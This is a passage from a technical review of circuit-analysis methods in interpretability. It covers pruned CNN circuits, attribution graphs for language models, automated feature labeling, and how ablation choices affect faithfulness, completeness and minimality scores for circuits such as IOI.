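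They tested the pruning on four standard image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18) and on a copy of AlexNet they had trained further with a penalty pushing whole kernels and filters toward zero. In each network, they picked 60 filters at random from the third convolutional layer onward. For each filter, they scored the upstream kernels on 2,000 images and pruned these kernels to leave circuits of 13 sizes, from 99% of the kernels down to 0.1%. They then correlated the filter's activations in each circuit with its activations in the full model on the same images.

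Gradient-based scores outperformed weight magnitude in all five networks, even the one whose training had already shrunk many weights. A kernel can have large weights because other filters depend on it, and magnitude doesn't distinguish its importance to those filters from its importance to the target.

The comparison used medians, which hid large differences between filters. Hamblin and colleagues pruned all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of the penalized AlexNet. With half the kernels left, every filter's correlation with the original stayed above 0.99. With fewer, some filters degraded quickly, while others stayed close to the original with only 0.1% of their kernels. Circuits small enough to draw therefore come from the filters that are easiest to prune, and may be a poor guide to how a typical filter works.

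The correlation is also a lenient measure. The score is its absolute value, so a circuit whose activations were always −0.5 times the original ones would score 1. That is acceptable for testing whether the circuit carries the same information, but later layers would receive very different numbers.

### Reading the diagram of one filter

The main example is conv3:56, the AlexNet filter whose circuit was cut to 13 kernels. In the diagram, the width of an edge is proportional to its kernel's ActGrad score, and its color shows the average sign of the kernel's weights. Each node shows a feature visualization, an image that a program generates by adjusting pixels until the filter responds as strongly as possible. The program ran on the circuit instead of the full model, so the images match the computation in the diagram. A small scatter plot next to the diagram compares the circuit's activations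 with those of the full model.

A reader of the diagram starts at the target filter and follows the thickest edges back toward the pixels. For conv3:56, these edges lead to a check for a magenta dot at the middle right of the area the filter covers, which Hamblin and colleagues consider the filter's most critical computation. Someone who saw only the full model's feature visualization might expect a far more complex computation.

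Extreme pruning can also cut every path from the image to the target filter. In the penalized AlexNet, this happened to 5.7% of circuits that kept 1% of their kernels, 29.8% of those that kept 0.5%, and 80.7% of those that kept 0.1%. A drawing immediately shows when a circuit is disconnected in this way. It also shows dead ends, which are kernels that receive no input or whose output goes nowhere.

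Each filter adds a constant, its bias, to its output, so a filter that has lost all its kernels still affects the filters after it, even though the diagram would show nothing flowing into it. Hamblin and colleagues deleted such filters, along with their biases, from the circuits they drew. This changed the correlation only when less than a tenth of the kernels remained, and even then the change was usually small.

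### Splitting a filter into subcircuits

Some filters respond strongly to things that seem unrelated. In the penalized AlexNet, conv5:9 responds to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Pictures alone can't establish whether the faces and cylinders share a visual property that people overlook, or whether the filter combines two separate detectors. Pruning can distinguish these cases, because if there are two detectors, a circuit pruned to preserve the response to terriers should lose the response to metal.

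Hamblin and colleagues pruned one subcircuit using the terrier images and another using the metal ones, at 70 sizes from 50% to 0.5% of the kernels. They measured how far the activations moved from their original values. As the subcircuits shrank, each lost its response to the other category well before it lost its response to its own. The subcircuits used largely the same kernels in the first layer and diverged in later layers.

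Any two sets of images might give somewhat different circuits, so the researchers ran a control. They mixed the terrier and metal images, split them at random into two halves, and pruned a subcircuit for each half. The subcircuits overlapped heavily in every layer, and each preserved the responses to the other half. The separation therefore came from the categories, not from using different images. A second filter, which responds to monkey faces and written text, also split into two subcircuits. Both filters came from a search for filters whose strongest responses fall into clusters, so the result doesn't show how common such splits are. The researchers didn't delete the terrier subcircuit from the full model to check whether the response to metal survived, so the dependence claim remains open.

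Their last example, the AlexNet filter conv4:53, looks like a detector of concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and rotations and mapped the filter's response to each. They then pruned a subcircuit for a single arc. It still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but not to other rotations. A subcircuit for a second arc behaved the same way at its own rotation, and the two shared less than 10% of their combined kernels. Right-angled corners lowered the filter's activation, and corners at different rotations did so through largely separate kernels. The filter therefore seems to combine curve detectors for different orientations with parts that stop it from responding to squares. A map over a whole family of shapes is better evidence for this than a gallery of the images that activate the filter most, because the map also includes inputs to which the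 filter responds weakly or negatively.

### Attribution graphs for language models

Single neurons in language models often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore diagrams a substitute for the model. The substitute uses a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the outputs of the MLP blocks using millions of features, only around a hundred of which are active at any position in the text. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model replaced that model's MLP blocks, the top prediction matched the full model's on half of a set of test prompts. OpenAI's diagrams of circuits in weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, show the model's own weights.

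For a drawing, they fit the substitute to one prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed "error nodes" and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each position in the text draws on the earlier ones. The outputs then match the full model's exactly on that prompt, although the mechanism may still differ. The nodes of the resulting attribution graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. An edge from source s to target t has the value

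edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the weight between the two in the frozen model. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before its activation threshold applies.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning too. The method takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. With these values in a matrix A, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

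B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. On one prompt about an acronym, the default graph had 55 nodes and accounted for 70% of the input to the important nodes. A graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87%, and one with 27 nodes accounted for 58%.

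Influence is calculated from absolute values, so it measures an edge's strength but not its sign. If a node receives edges of +3, −3 and +0.5, they get 46%, 46% and 8% of the influence, even though the first two cancel out.

In the viewer, clicking on a node shows text samples that activate the feature it represents and the next tokens that feature promotes or suppresses. The reader can then group nodes into "supernodes". For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so the researchers merged them. Their simplified diagram runs from each word to features for writing its first letter, and from there to "DAG". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They also didn't measure how well the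 features in each group belong together, and left readers to judge.

Anthropic (2025) released the software in May 2025, with a viewer on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the features of language models. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that by August the site also let users change a feature's activation and see the effect.

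### What the graphs leave out

Graphs that freeze attention don't show why the model attended to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases. Neuronpedia has a newer type of graph for the model Qwen3-1.7B that adds attention nodes, drawn as triangles, and lists the features that caused the model to attend to a position.

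The graphs also show only active features, though inactive ones can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. Those inactive features are needed to explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the default graph omits them. Error nodes also hide parts of the computation, but the graph shows where they are. When the researchers gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

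*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, draws circuits with a slider for adjusting the threshold and can show circuits from different methods or random seeds side by side. *ADAG* (2026) draws the model's own MLP neurons and automatically groups and describes them.

| View | What it encodes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram by Hamblin and colleagues | Edge width: score. Edge color: average sign of the weights. Picture: input that excites the node most | Kernels below the cutoff; responses to less exciting inputs |
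| *CircuitKIT* | Node color: type of component. Node size and edge opacity: scores | Low-scoring edges, which are nearly transparent |
| Attribution graph by Ameisen and colleagues | Nodes: active features, tokens and errors. Edges: direct effects on one prompt | Reasons for attention; inactive features; the content of error nodes |
| *ADAG* | Nodes: tokens, neurons and next tokens. Groups: an automatic description of several neurons | Neurons below the threshold; differences within a group |

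### Automatic labels

Labeling hundreds of features by hand is slow, and several tools now use language models to do it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) produces labeled groups that Neuronpedia can display, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) writes an explanation for each feature and lets users intervene on whole groups.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, also tested how good the labels are. They prune before labeling because labeling costs money. Labeling and checking one feature cost about $0.0235, or $98 for everything active on a typical prompt in the model Llama-3.2-1B, against at most $2.35 for the top 100. For each surviving feature, the language model GPT-5.2 reads the 40 text samples that activate it most and writes a description. A second model, GPT-5 mini, then helps to check the description in three ways:

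- Clarity: GPT-5 mini writes new text from the description alone, and the researchers measure whether that text activates the feature more than control text does.
- Purity: they test whether the description separates real sentences that strongly activate the feature from those that don't.
- Responsiveness: they test whether real sentences that fit the description reliably activate the feature.

Each score has a maximum of 1, and higher is better. On the Python documentation task, the best pruning method for Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.77 for clarity, 0.58 for purity and 0.65 for responsiveness with 50 features per prompt. With 100 features, the scores fell to 0.64, 0.40 and 0.49. New text written to fit a feature's label therefore usually activated the feature, but the label was worse at predicting which real sentences would activate it.

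A well-labeled circuit that is small enough for a person to understand can still be unfaithful, leaving out most of the model's behavior. On the John and Mary task, Chen and colleagues' own pruning methods recovered only 34–40% of the full model's preference for the right name with 100 features per prompt. With 800 features, the methods recovered 76% in Llama-3.2-1B and 90% in Gemma-2-2B, but the researchers consider circuits of 400 or more features hard to understand.

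The checks treat each feature separately, so they don't test how features combine. The toy network and its variant that needs both detectors could have the same diagram, with edges from A, B and D to the output. Chen and colleagues have a score that captures the difference:

synergy(A, B) = M(A and B) − M(A) − M(B)

where M is how much of the behavior returns when a researcher restores those features. Starting from the corrupted input, restoring A, B or both in the toy network adds 4 each time, so the synergy is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. In the variant, restoring either one adds nothing and restoring both adds 4, so the synergy is +4. In Llama-3.2-1B, a feature for words that start with J had positive synergy with a feature for given names, and strongly negative synergy with a feature for "Jacob", which probably duplicates part of its work.

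### How diagrams mislead, and how to check them

Published diagrams are rarely random samples. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on cases where attention was not central to the computation. A good case study shows that a method can work, but not how often it does. To allow a fairer judgment, Ameisen and colleagues also published randomly chosen features, along with graphs for a random sample of prompts.

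Labels can be wrong because strong activations show only part of what a feature does. While studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. From its text samples, they had concluded that it represented any sum ending in 5. They found such mistakes by plotting each feature's response to all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most behaviors have too many possible inputs to test them all, so researchers usually test a label on new examples, including ones that activate the feature weakly. Input samples can also fail to show that a feature's role is to promote a particular next word. A labeling method in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) therefore also uses the words that a feature promotes most.

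Averaging positive and negative weights can make a strong connection look neutral. For example, a kernel of nine weights with +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right has an average of 0, yet it responds strongly where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one. Drawing the nine weights as a small grid solves this problem, and a diagram with 13 kernels has room for the grids. Supernodes, which are groups of features, carry a similar risk because two features in one group may push the output in opposite directions. Ameisen and colleagues try to group only features whose effects have the same sign, and a reader can check this by opening the group.

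A threshold can hide many weak edges that matter together. If a diagram shows one edge that adds 4 to a node and hides a hundred that each subtract 0.03, the hidden edges cancel three quarters of the visible one. Lowering the threshold also brings back parts of the mechanism. For a prompt about Arthur and Ruby, Chen and colleagues found a feature that responds to the "and" joining the two names, which was in the 100-feature circuit but missing from the 50-feature one. Changing the threshold and noting what appears is a quick check, and ablating everything below the cutoff at once is a stronger one.

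The overall shape of a circuit diagram can depend on how the kernels are scored. When Hamblin and colleagues kept a tenth of the kernels, their circuits included almost every kernel in the first layer. After they rescaled the scores within each layer, the circuits kept only 35–60% of those kernels, and their activations matched the original network's better for some filters and worse for others. The wide first layer was therefore partly a result of the scoring.

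Pictures generated from the circuit show only what the circuit responds to. If detector A in the toy network recognizes the cue by its color and B by its outline, a picture generated from the circuit of A and D would show only the color, although the full model also responds to the outline. Researchers can check for such losses by generating a picture from each network and running both pictures through both networks. If a picture activates the full model strongly but the circuit only weakly, pruning has removed something the full model responds to. Hamblin and colleagues printed the full model's picture of conv3:56 next to the diagram. The contrast between them may mean that the filter is simpler than it looks or that the circuit has lost part of it.

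### Which claims looking can support

Inspecting a diagram is enough to establish which parts a circuit contains and whether any path connects its input to its output. A plot can also establish what a feature responds to if it covers every relevant input, as the addition plots do. In an attribution graph, the direct edges are exact for the frozen substitute model on the prompt shown. These claims are all about the circuit or the frozen substitute model.

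A measurement, such as the scatter plot next to the diagram of conv3:56, supports the behavior claim, while the dependence claim requires ablations of the full model. For the mechanism claim, a diagram provides predictions to test. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the full model on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but leaves many individual edges uncertain. They point out that a direct edge is almost certain to pass this kind of test when attention is frozen, so the informative predictions are about effects two or more steps away. In their case studies, they often had to set features to negative values to change the output, and they usually reported results for the choice of layers that gave the largest effect.

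Such predictions were only partly correct in an addition example. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the diagram has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, keeping the 9 and changing the last digit as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Both results fit the separate paths in the diagram, but only the first fits the explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

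Hamblin and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether people read these diagrams correctly. A user study could build on the addition experiment by giving readers the graph and asking them what the model will answer once a researcher suppresses a given feature. It could then compare their predictions with those of people who saw only the prompt.

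## Does the circuit reproduce the full model's behavior?

Papers usually use a single faithfulness score to support the claim that a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. That score depends on the circuit, but also on how the researcher measures the match between the circuit's outputs and the full model's, and on what replaces the ablated parts of the model outside the circuit.

### Three measures and what they ignore

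For tasks with one right and one wrong answer, the usual measure is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

share recovered = (average logit difference of the circuit) / (average logit difference of the full model)

At 100%, the circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one by the same margin, on average, as the full model does. Above 100% the margin is larger, and below 0% the circuit scores the wrong answer higher. The measure ignores every other word in the vocabulary, so a circuit could reach 100% even if its top prediction is an unrelated word such as "the".

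It also ignores how well the model would do with everything ablated. Many papers therefore subtract that baseline:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average of the chosen metric, M is the full model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component under study is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this version with mean ablation. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 2, the circuit reproduces 75% of the full model's logit difference, but F is 50%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses the model's result on the corrupted input as the baseline and, following Hanna and colleagues, counts a circuit as faithful if it scores at least 85%.

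The KL divergence compares the predictions for all words t:

D = Σ p_M(t) · log(p_M(t) / p_C(t))

The measure is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. It doesn't distinguish a circuit that does the task better than the full model from one that does it worse. A value such as 0.3 is also hard to interpret without a comparison.

Task accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer is right. It doesn't measure the margin, so a circuit that favors the right answer by 0.01 scores the same as one that favors it by 5. A circuit also scores higher for being right where the full model is wrong, although a faithful circuit should repeat the model's mistakes.

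Some studies use the probability of the right answer instead. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored single attention heads in a model running on corrupted prompts. They detected both of the heads known to work against the right answer when they measured logit difference or KL divergence, but only one when they measured probability. Probability can miss such heads because it has little room to fall when it is already near zero. They recommend the logit difference.

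### The IOI circuit and its 87%

In the task with John and Mary, called indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete the sentence with the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand how GPT-2 Small does this, and their circuit has since become a standard test case. On 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, the full model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

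The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each active only at certain positions in the text. Its main steps are:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred before. Induction heads do the same job by another route, with help from heads that attend to the previous word.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this on and steer later heads away from the repeated name (S stands for subject).
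3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes the backup heads and the negative heads described earlier.

To test whether the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside it. They took the averages from prompts with three unrelated names (ABC prompts), because every IOI prompt repeats a name and an average over IOI prompts would preserve that information. They also averaged within each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46.

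This score covers attention heads only. The researchers left all the MLP blocks running, and the model couldn't do the task when they ablated every MLP block after the first. The 87% therefore doesn't mean that 26 heads can do the task alone.

### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues tested how far such scores depend on the procedure. They describe an ablation test by six choices:

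| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the nodes | Heads and MLP blocks, separate inputs to each head, neurons, features | Heads |
| Type of component ablated | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Substitute value | Zero, mean, resampled activation, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit doesn't specify | Specific positions |
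| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted run | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

The seven earlier studies they reviewed had each used a different combination. Even differences that look harmless can affect the result. For instance, a researcher can run the model on a clean prompt and replace everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations, or run it on a corrupted prompt and insert clean activations into the circuit's nodes. Both procedures seem to test whether the circuit is enough for the behavior, but in the second, the clean signal can leave the circuit's nodes along edges outside the circuit, so other parts of the model can help.

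Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit with different ablation settings, still measuring the share of logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation lowered it, although for edges the drop was not statistically significant. Ablating at every position, instead of respecting the positions specified in the circuit, also lowered it. Some combinations of settings gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

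Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at specific positions, so the test closest to their proposal ablates edges at specific positions. The median score in that test was well over 100%, which is also a mismatch, because the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. This might happen if the circuit lacks some of the parts that weaken the full model's preference for that name. Capping such scores at 100% would hide the mismatch, and *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* does not cap them. *CircuitKIT* likewise keeps the sign of negative scores, because a negative score means that an intervention pushed the model below its result on the corrupted input.

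The score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more ABC prompts to calculate the mean. It was also higher for prompts that mention the repeated name first than for those that mention the right answer first.

### Averages that hide single prompts

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 2/2.25 = 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit by dividing first. Dividing first makes the score sensitive to prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name, because these can produce enormous percentages. A few prompts in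 Miller and colleagues' test scored tens of thousands of percent.

The ratio of averages is more stable, but it lets opposite errors cancel. A circuit that recovers 50% on half the prompts and 150% on the other half can score 100% without matching the model on any of them. On the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

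*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched a million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs for each of three circuits to find those where the circuit's output differed most from the full model's. For the IOI circuit and a circuit that completes Python documentation, the worst KL divergences were more than five standard deviations above the mean. A circuit for the year task matched the full model much better on its worst inputs.

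### Prompts the model gets wrong

A circuit can score well on average without reproducing any of the full model's mistakes, so the prompts the model gets wrong are especially useful to check individually. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 Small wrongly preferred the repeated name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The paper measured how often the circuit found by Wang and colleagues gave the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model got right and those it got wrong.

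| Ablation | Faithfulness F | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample from ABC prompts | 64.4% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal (explained below) | 90.6% | 100% | 10.0% |

Under mean ablation, the circuit corrected about 85% of the model's mistakes. The higher figure under resampling is weaker evidence than it looks, because picking at random between the two possible names would match half of the errors. Under resampling, the circuit also gave more wrong answers where the model was right.

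Circuits optimized for KL divergence still miss most of the full model's errors, even though that measure counts every departure from the model. Under mean ablation, circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. The model makes an error on fewer than one prompt in a hundred, so errors have little influence on the average divergence. When Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight in a separate run of ACDC, the share reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on the other prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

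Models tend to err when they only slightly prefer one answer, and any small disturbance could flip those choices. This might explain the gap, so Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by similar margins. The gap narrowed in several multiple-choice tasks but remained in every IOI test.

The errors the circuit had failed to reproduce also came from identifiable parts of the model. The researchers added 63 combinations of a head and a position to the IOI circuit and tested it on new prompts. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced a median of 29.3%. Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence, which has no role in the three-step account of IOI. When the added heads received information about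 a "snack" instead of, say, a "bone", the circuit switched back to the right name on 107 of 137 prompts.

### When the right circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues tested whether a single procedure is correct and the others are bad measurements. They used the two tiny compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues had used to check ACDC. One of them, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

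In this model, one edge runs from the input directly to an attention head in the second layer. The model uses this edge only for each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation deletes the position, so the model fails and the edge must be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the position with an identical one from another input, so the model's behavior doesn't change and the edge can be left out.

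ACDC seemed to do badly because Conmy and colleagues had searched with resampled activations but scored the results against the circuit needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues scored it against the circuit needed under resampling, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly, and so did edge-based versions of two other methods. So even when the full program is known, the prompts alone don't determine the right circuit.

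Component D in the toy network plays the same role as the position signal. If D is set to zero, the circuit made of A and B outputs 4 where the full model outputs 5, so it scores 80%. If D is set to its mean, which is 1, the circuit outputs 5 and scores 100%. The scores differ because using the mean counts D's constant 1 as background rather than as part of the behavior the circuit has to reproduce.

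For IOI, the background includes the expectation that the next word will be a name. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the parts that produce this expectation, and mean ablation for those who take it as given and want to know how the model picks the name.

### The case for each substitute

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, so it needs no second dataset and removes constant information along with everything else. Its weakness is that later components may rely on the average output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, and *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses it only as a robustness check. In that study, a model kept much of its accuracy when every head outside one comparison set was zeroed, but removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit. Zeroing can therefore raise a set's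 score by removing other heads that interfere with the task.

Mean ablation keeps the offset and gives the same result every time. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers it to patching between paired prompts because it yields much more complete circuits, which omit fewer of the parts the model uses. The paper also lists the standard objections, including that an average may be a value the model never produces and that averaging can remove variation the model needs.

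The mean must also come from suitable inputs. Averaging over an equal mix of clean and corrupted inputs makes even the empty circuit of the toy network output 5 and score 100%. Averaging over corrupted inputs alone makes it output 1, as it should. Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts for a similar reason.

Resample ablation inserts activations that the model really produced. Zhang and Nanda prefer swapping words in the prompt to adding random noise to those words, because noise can break the model's normal processing. In their IOI tests, noise made one of the duplicate-token heads appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps.

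But an activation taken from a real prompt may carry that prompt's answer. Miller and colleagues retested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, as expected from guessing. Resampling the whole model gave 0%, because every corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling but did much better under mean ablation. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the low score doesn't refute them.

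Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a substitute can do damage. Deletion removes what the component knew about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives signals that contradict each other. Only deletion reveals what the component contributed. To reduce spoofing, they replace each component with the constant that does the least harm:

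a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M with the component set to a, M)]

L is the difference between the two sets of predictions, measured for IOI by KL divergence, and E is the average over the task distribution. There is no formula for a*, so the method starts at the mean and improves it by gradient descent. No other substitute chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than a*, as measured by L. The damage from a random substitute is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

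On IOI, the damage from optimally ablating a typical head or MLP block was 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling a random prompt. By this account, spoofing causes most of the damage those three methods measure. For resampling from the matched corrupted prompt, the figure was 89%. This supports using matched pairs where they exist, but many behaviors have no natural corrupted prompt. A matched prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so its activations can leak useful information.

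The difference was also large for whole circuits. Among circuits with 1,000 edges, the best one under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 32% lower than the best under matched resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compared better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower, whereas under the other methods even smaller circuits had divergences 84–85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favor of their method, but their argument assumes that careful manual work would have found most of the important parts.

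Optimal ablation can overstate how well a circuit works, because it replaces the missing parts with the constants that give the best result. If the task distribution of the toy network contains only clean inputs, the constants a = b = 1 give the right output every time, and the detectors look useless. In IOI the right name changes from prompt to prompt, so no constant can supply it. The constants are optimal only for the quantity that the researcher minimized. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the constants minimized KL divergence, and the IOI circuit recovered less of the logit difference with them than with plain means. The best constants also depend on which other parts are missing, so ACDC would have to retrain them at every step. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) avoids this by learning one vector for each component in advance and using it throughout the search.

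### Choosing between two circuits

A score that shifts with the procedure could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They checked which circuit in each pair had the lower KL divergence on one set of prompts and which did better on new prompts. They always measured performance on the new prompts under resample ablation, in most tasks by how often the circuit gave the full model's answer. They counted a pair as misranked when the two comparisons favored different circuits.

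They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of subnetwork probing 30 times each on IOI and three other language-model tasks. The KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs under resampling, 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation. The logit difference gave similar results, with 16.4% misranked under resampling.

These figures don't establish that resampling is the best of the three, because the test on new prompts also used resampling, which favored scores calculated the same way. The mistakes under resampling were mostly small, with the misranked choice worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the search method. Under zero ablation, the average difference reached 11.8 points for circuits from subnetwork probing.

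Geng and colleagues trace the errors to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still receive input from the ablated parts, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the substituted signals, even if it doesn't match what the model normally does. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's own signals on some of the ablated connections, leaving both circuits unchanged. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections where this corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which makes success easier. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restored signals overturn a good ranking. Until that is tested, a small lead in faithfulness is a poor reason to prefer one circuit to another of the same size, especially if the lead disappears under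 a second kind of ablation.

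## Has pruning left out working parts or kept idle ones?

A circuit with a perfect faithfulness score can still lack components that the full model uses, because other components can compensate for their absence, or include components that do nothing. Wang and colleagues devised a completeness test for missing components and a minimality test for idle ones, and applied both to their IOI circuit.

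### Removing the same parts from both

To test completeness, a researcher picks some of the circuit's components, ablates them in both the circuit and the full model, and compares the outputs. If the circuit contains everything the full model uses, the two outputs should change in the same way. Wang and colleagues measure the gap as

incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Here C is the circuit, M is the full model, K is the set of ablated components, ∖ means "without", and F is the average logit difference. A complete circuit has a small gap for every K. When K is empty, the formula compares the circuit with the full model, as a faithfulness test does.

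In the toy network, the circuit made of B alone outputs 5 on clean inputs when everything else takes its corrupted value, so its faithfulness is 100%. If a researcher ablates B in both the full model and the circuit, the full model still outputs 5 because A detects the cue, but the circuit has nothing left and outputs 1. This gap of 4 means the circuit is incomplete. The circuit made of A and B has no gap for any K. It and the full model both output 5 when one detector is ablated and 1 when both are.

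The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues therefore tried ten random sets, then whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. They also ran a greedy search that built K one head at a time, each time adding whichever of ten random candidates made the gap largest.

The random sets and whole classes gave only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit is therefore incomplete by this test. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads with different functions, so the researchers couldn't tell what the circuit was missing. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a head that attends to the previous word.

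They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46, so a researcher relying on faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler one. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to reveal large gaps in it. The two circuits did about equally badly in the greedy search, so the extra heads had fixed the failures that were easy to find but not those that were hardest to find.

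### Finding a setting where each part matters

The obvious test for idle parts is to remove each component and see whether the output changes. In the toy network this would reject both A and B, since neither matters while the other is running. Wang and colleagues therefore let the researcher ablate some other set K first, and then measure the effect of removing component v:

minimality score = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

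A component passes if it scores high for at least one choice of K, the set of other components removed beforehand. Suppose a circuit consists of A, B and C. Removing A alone doesn't change the output, but removing A after B lowers it from 5 to 1. Removing B after A has the same effect, so both pass. Removing C never changes the output for any K, so C is idle. In a large circuit, a component that fails for every K the researcher tries might still pass for another, and only an exhaustive search or a formal proof could rule that out.

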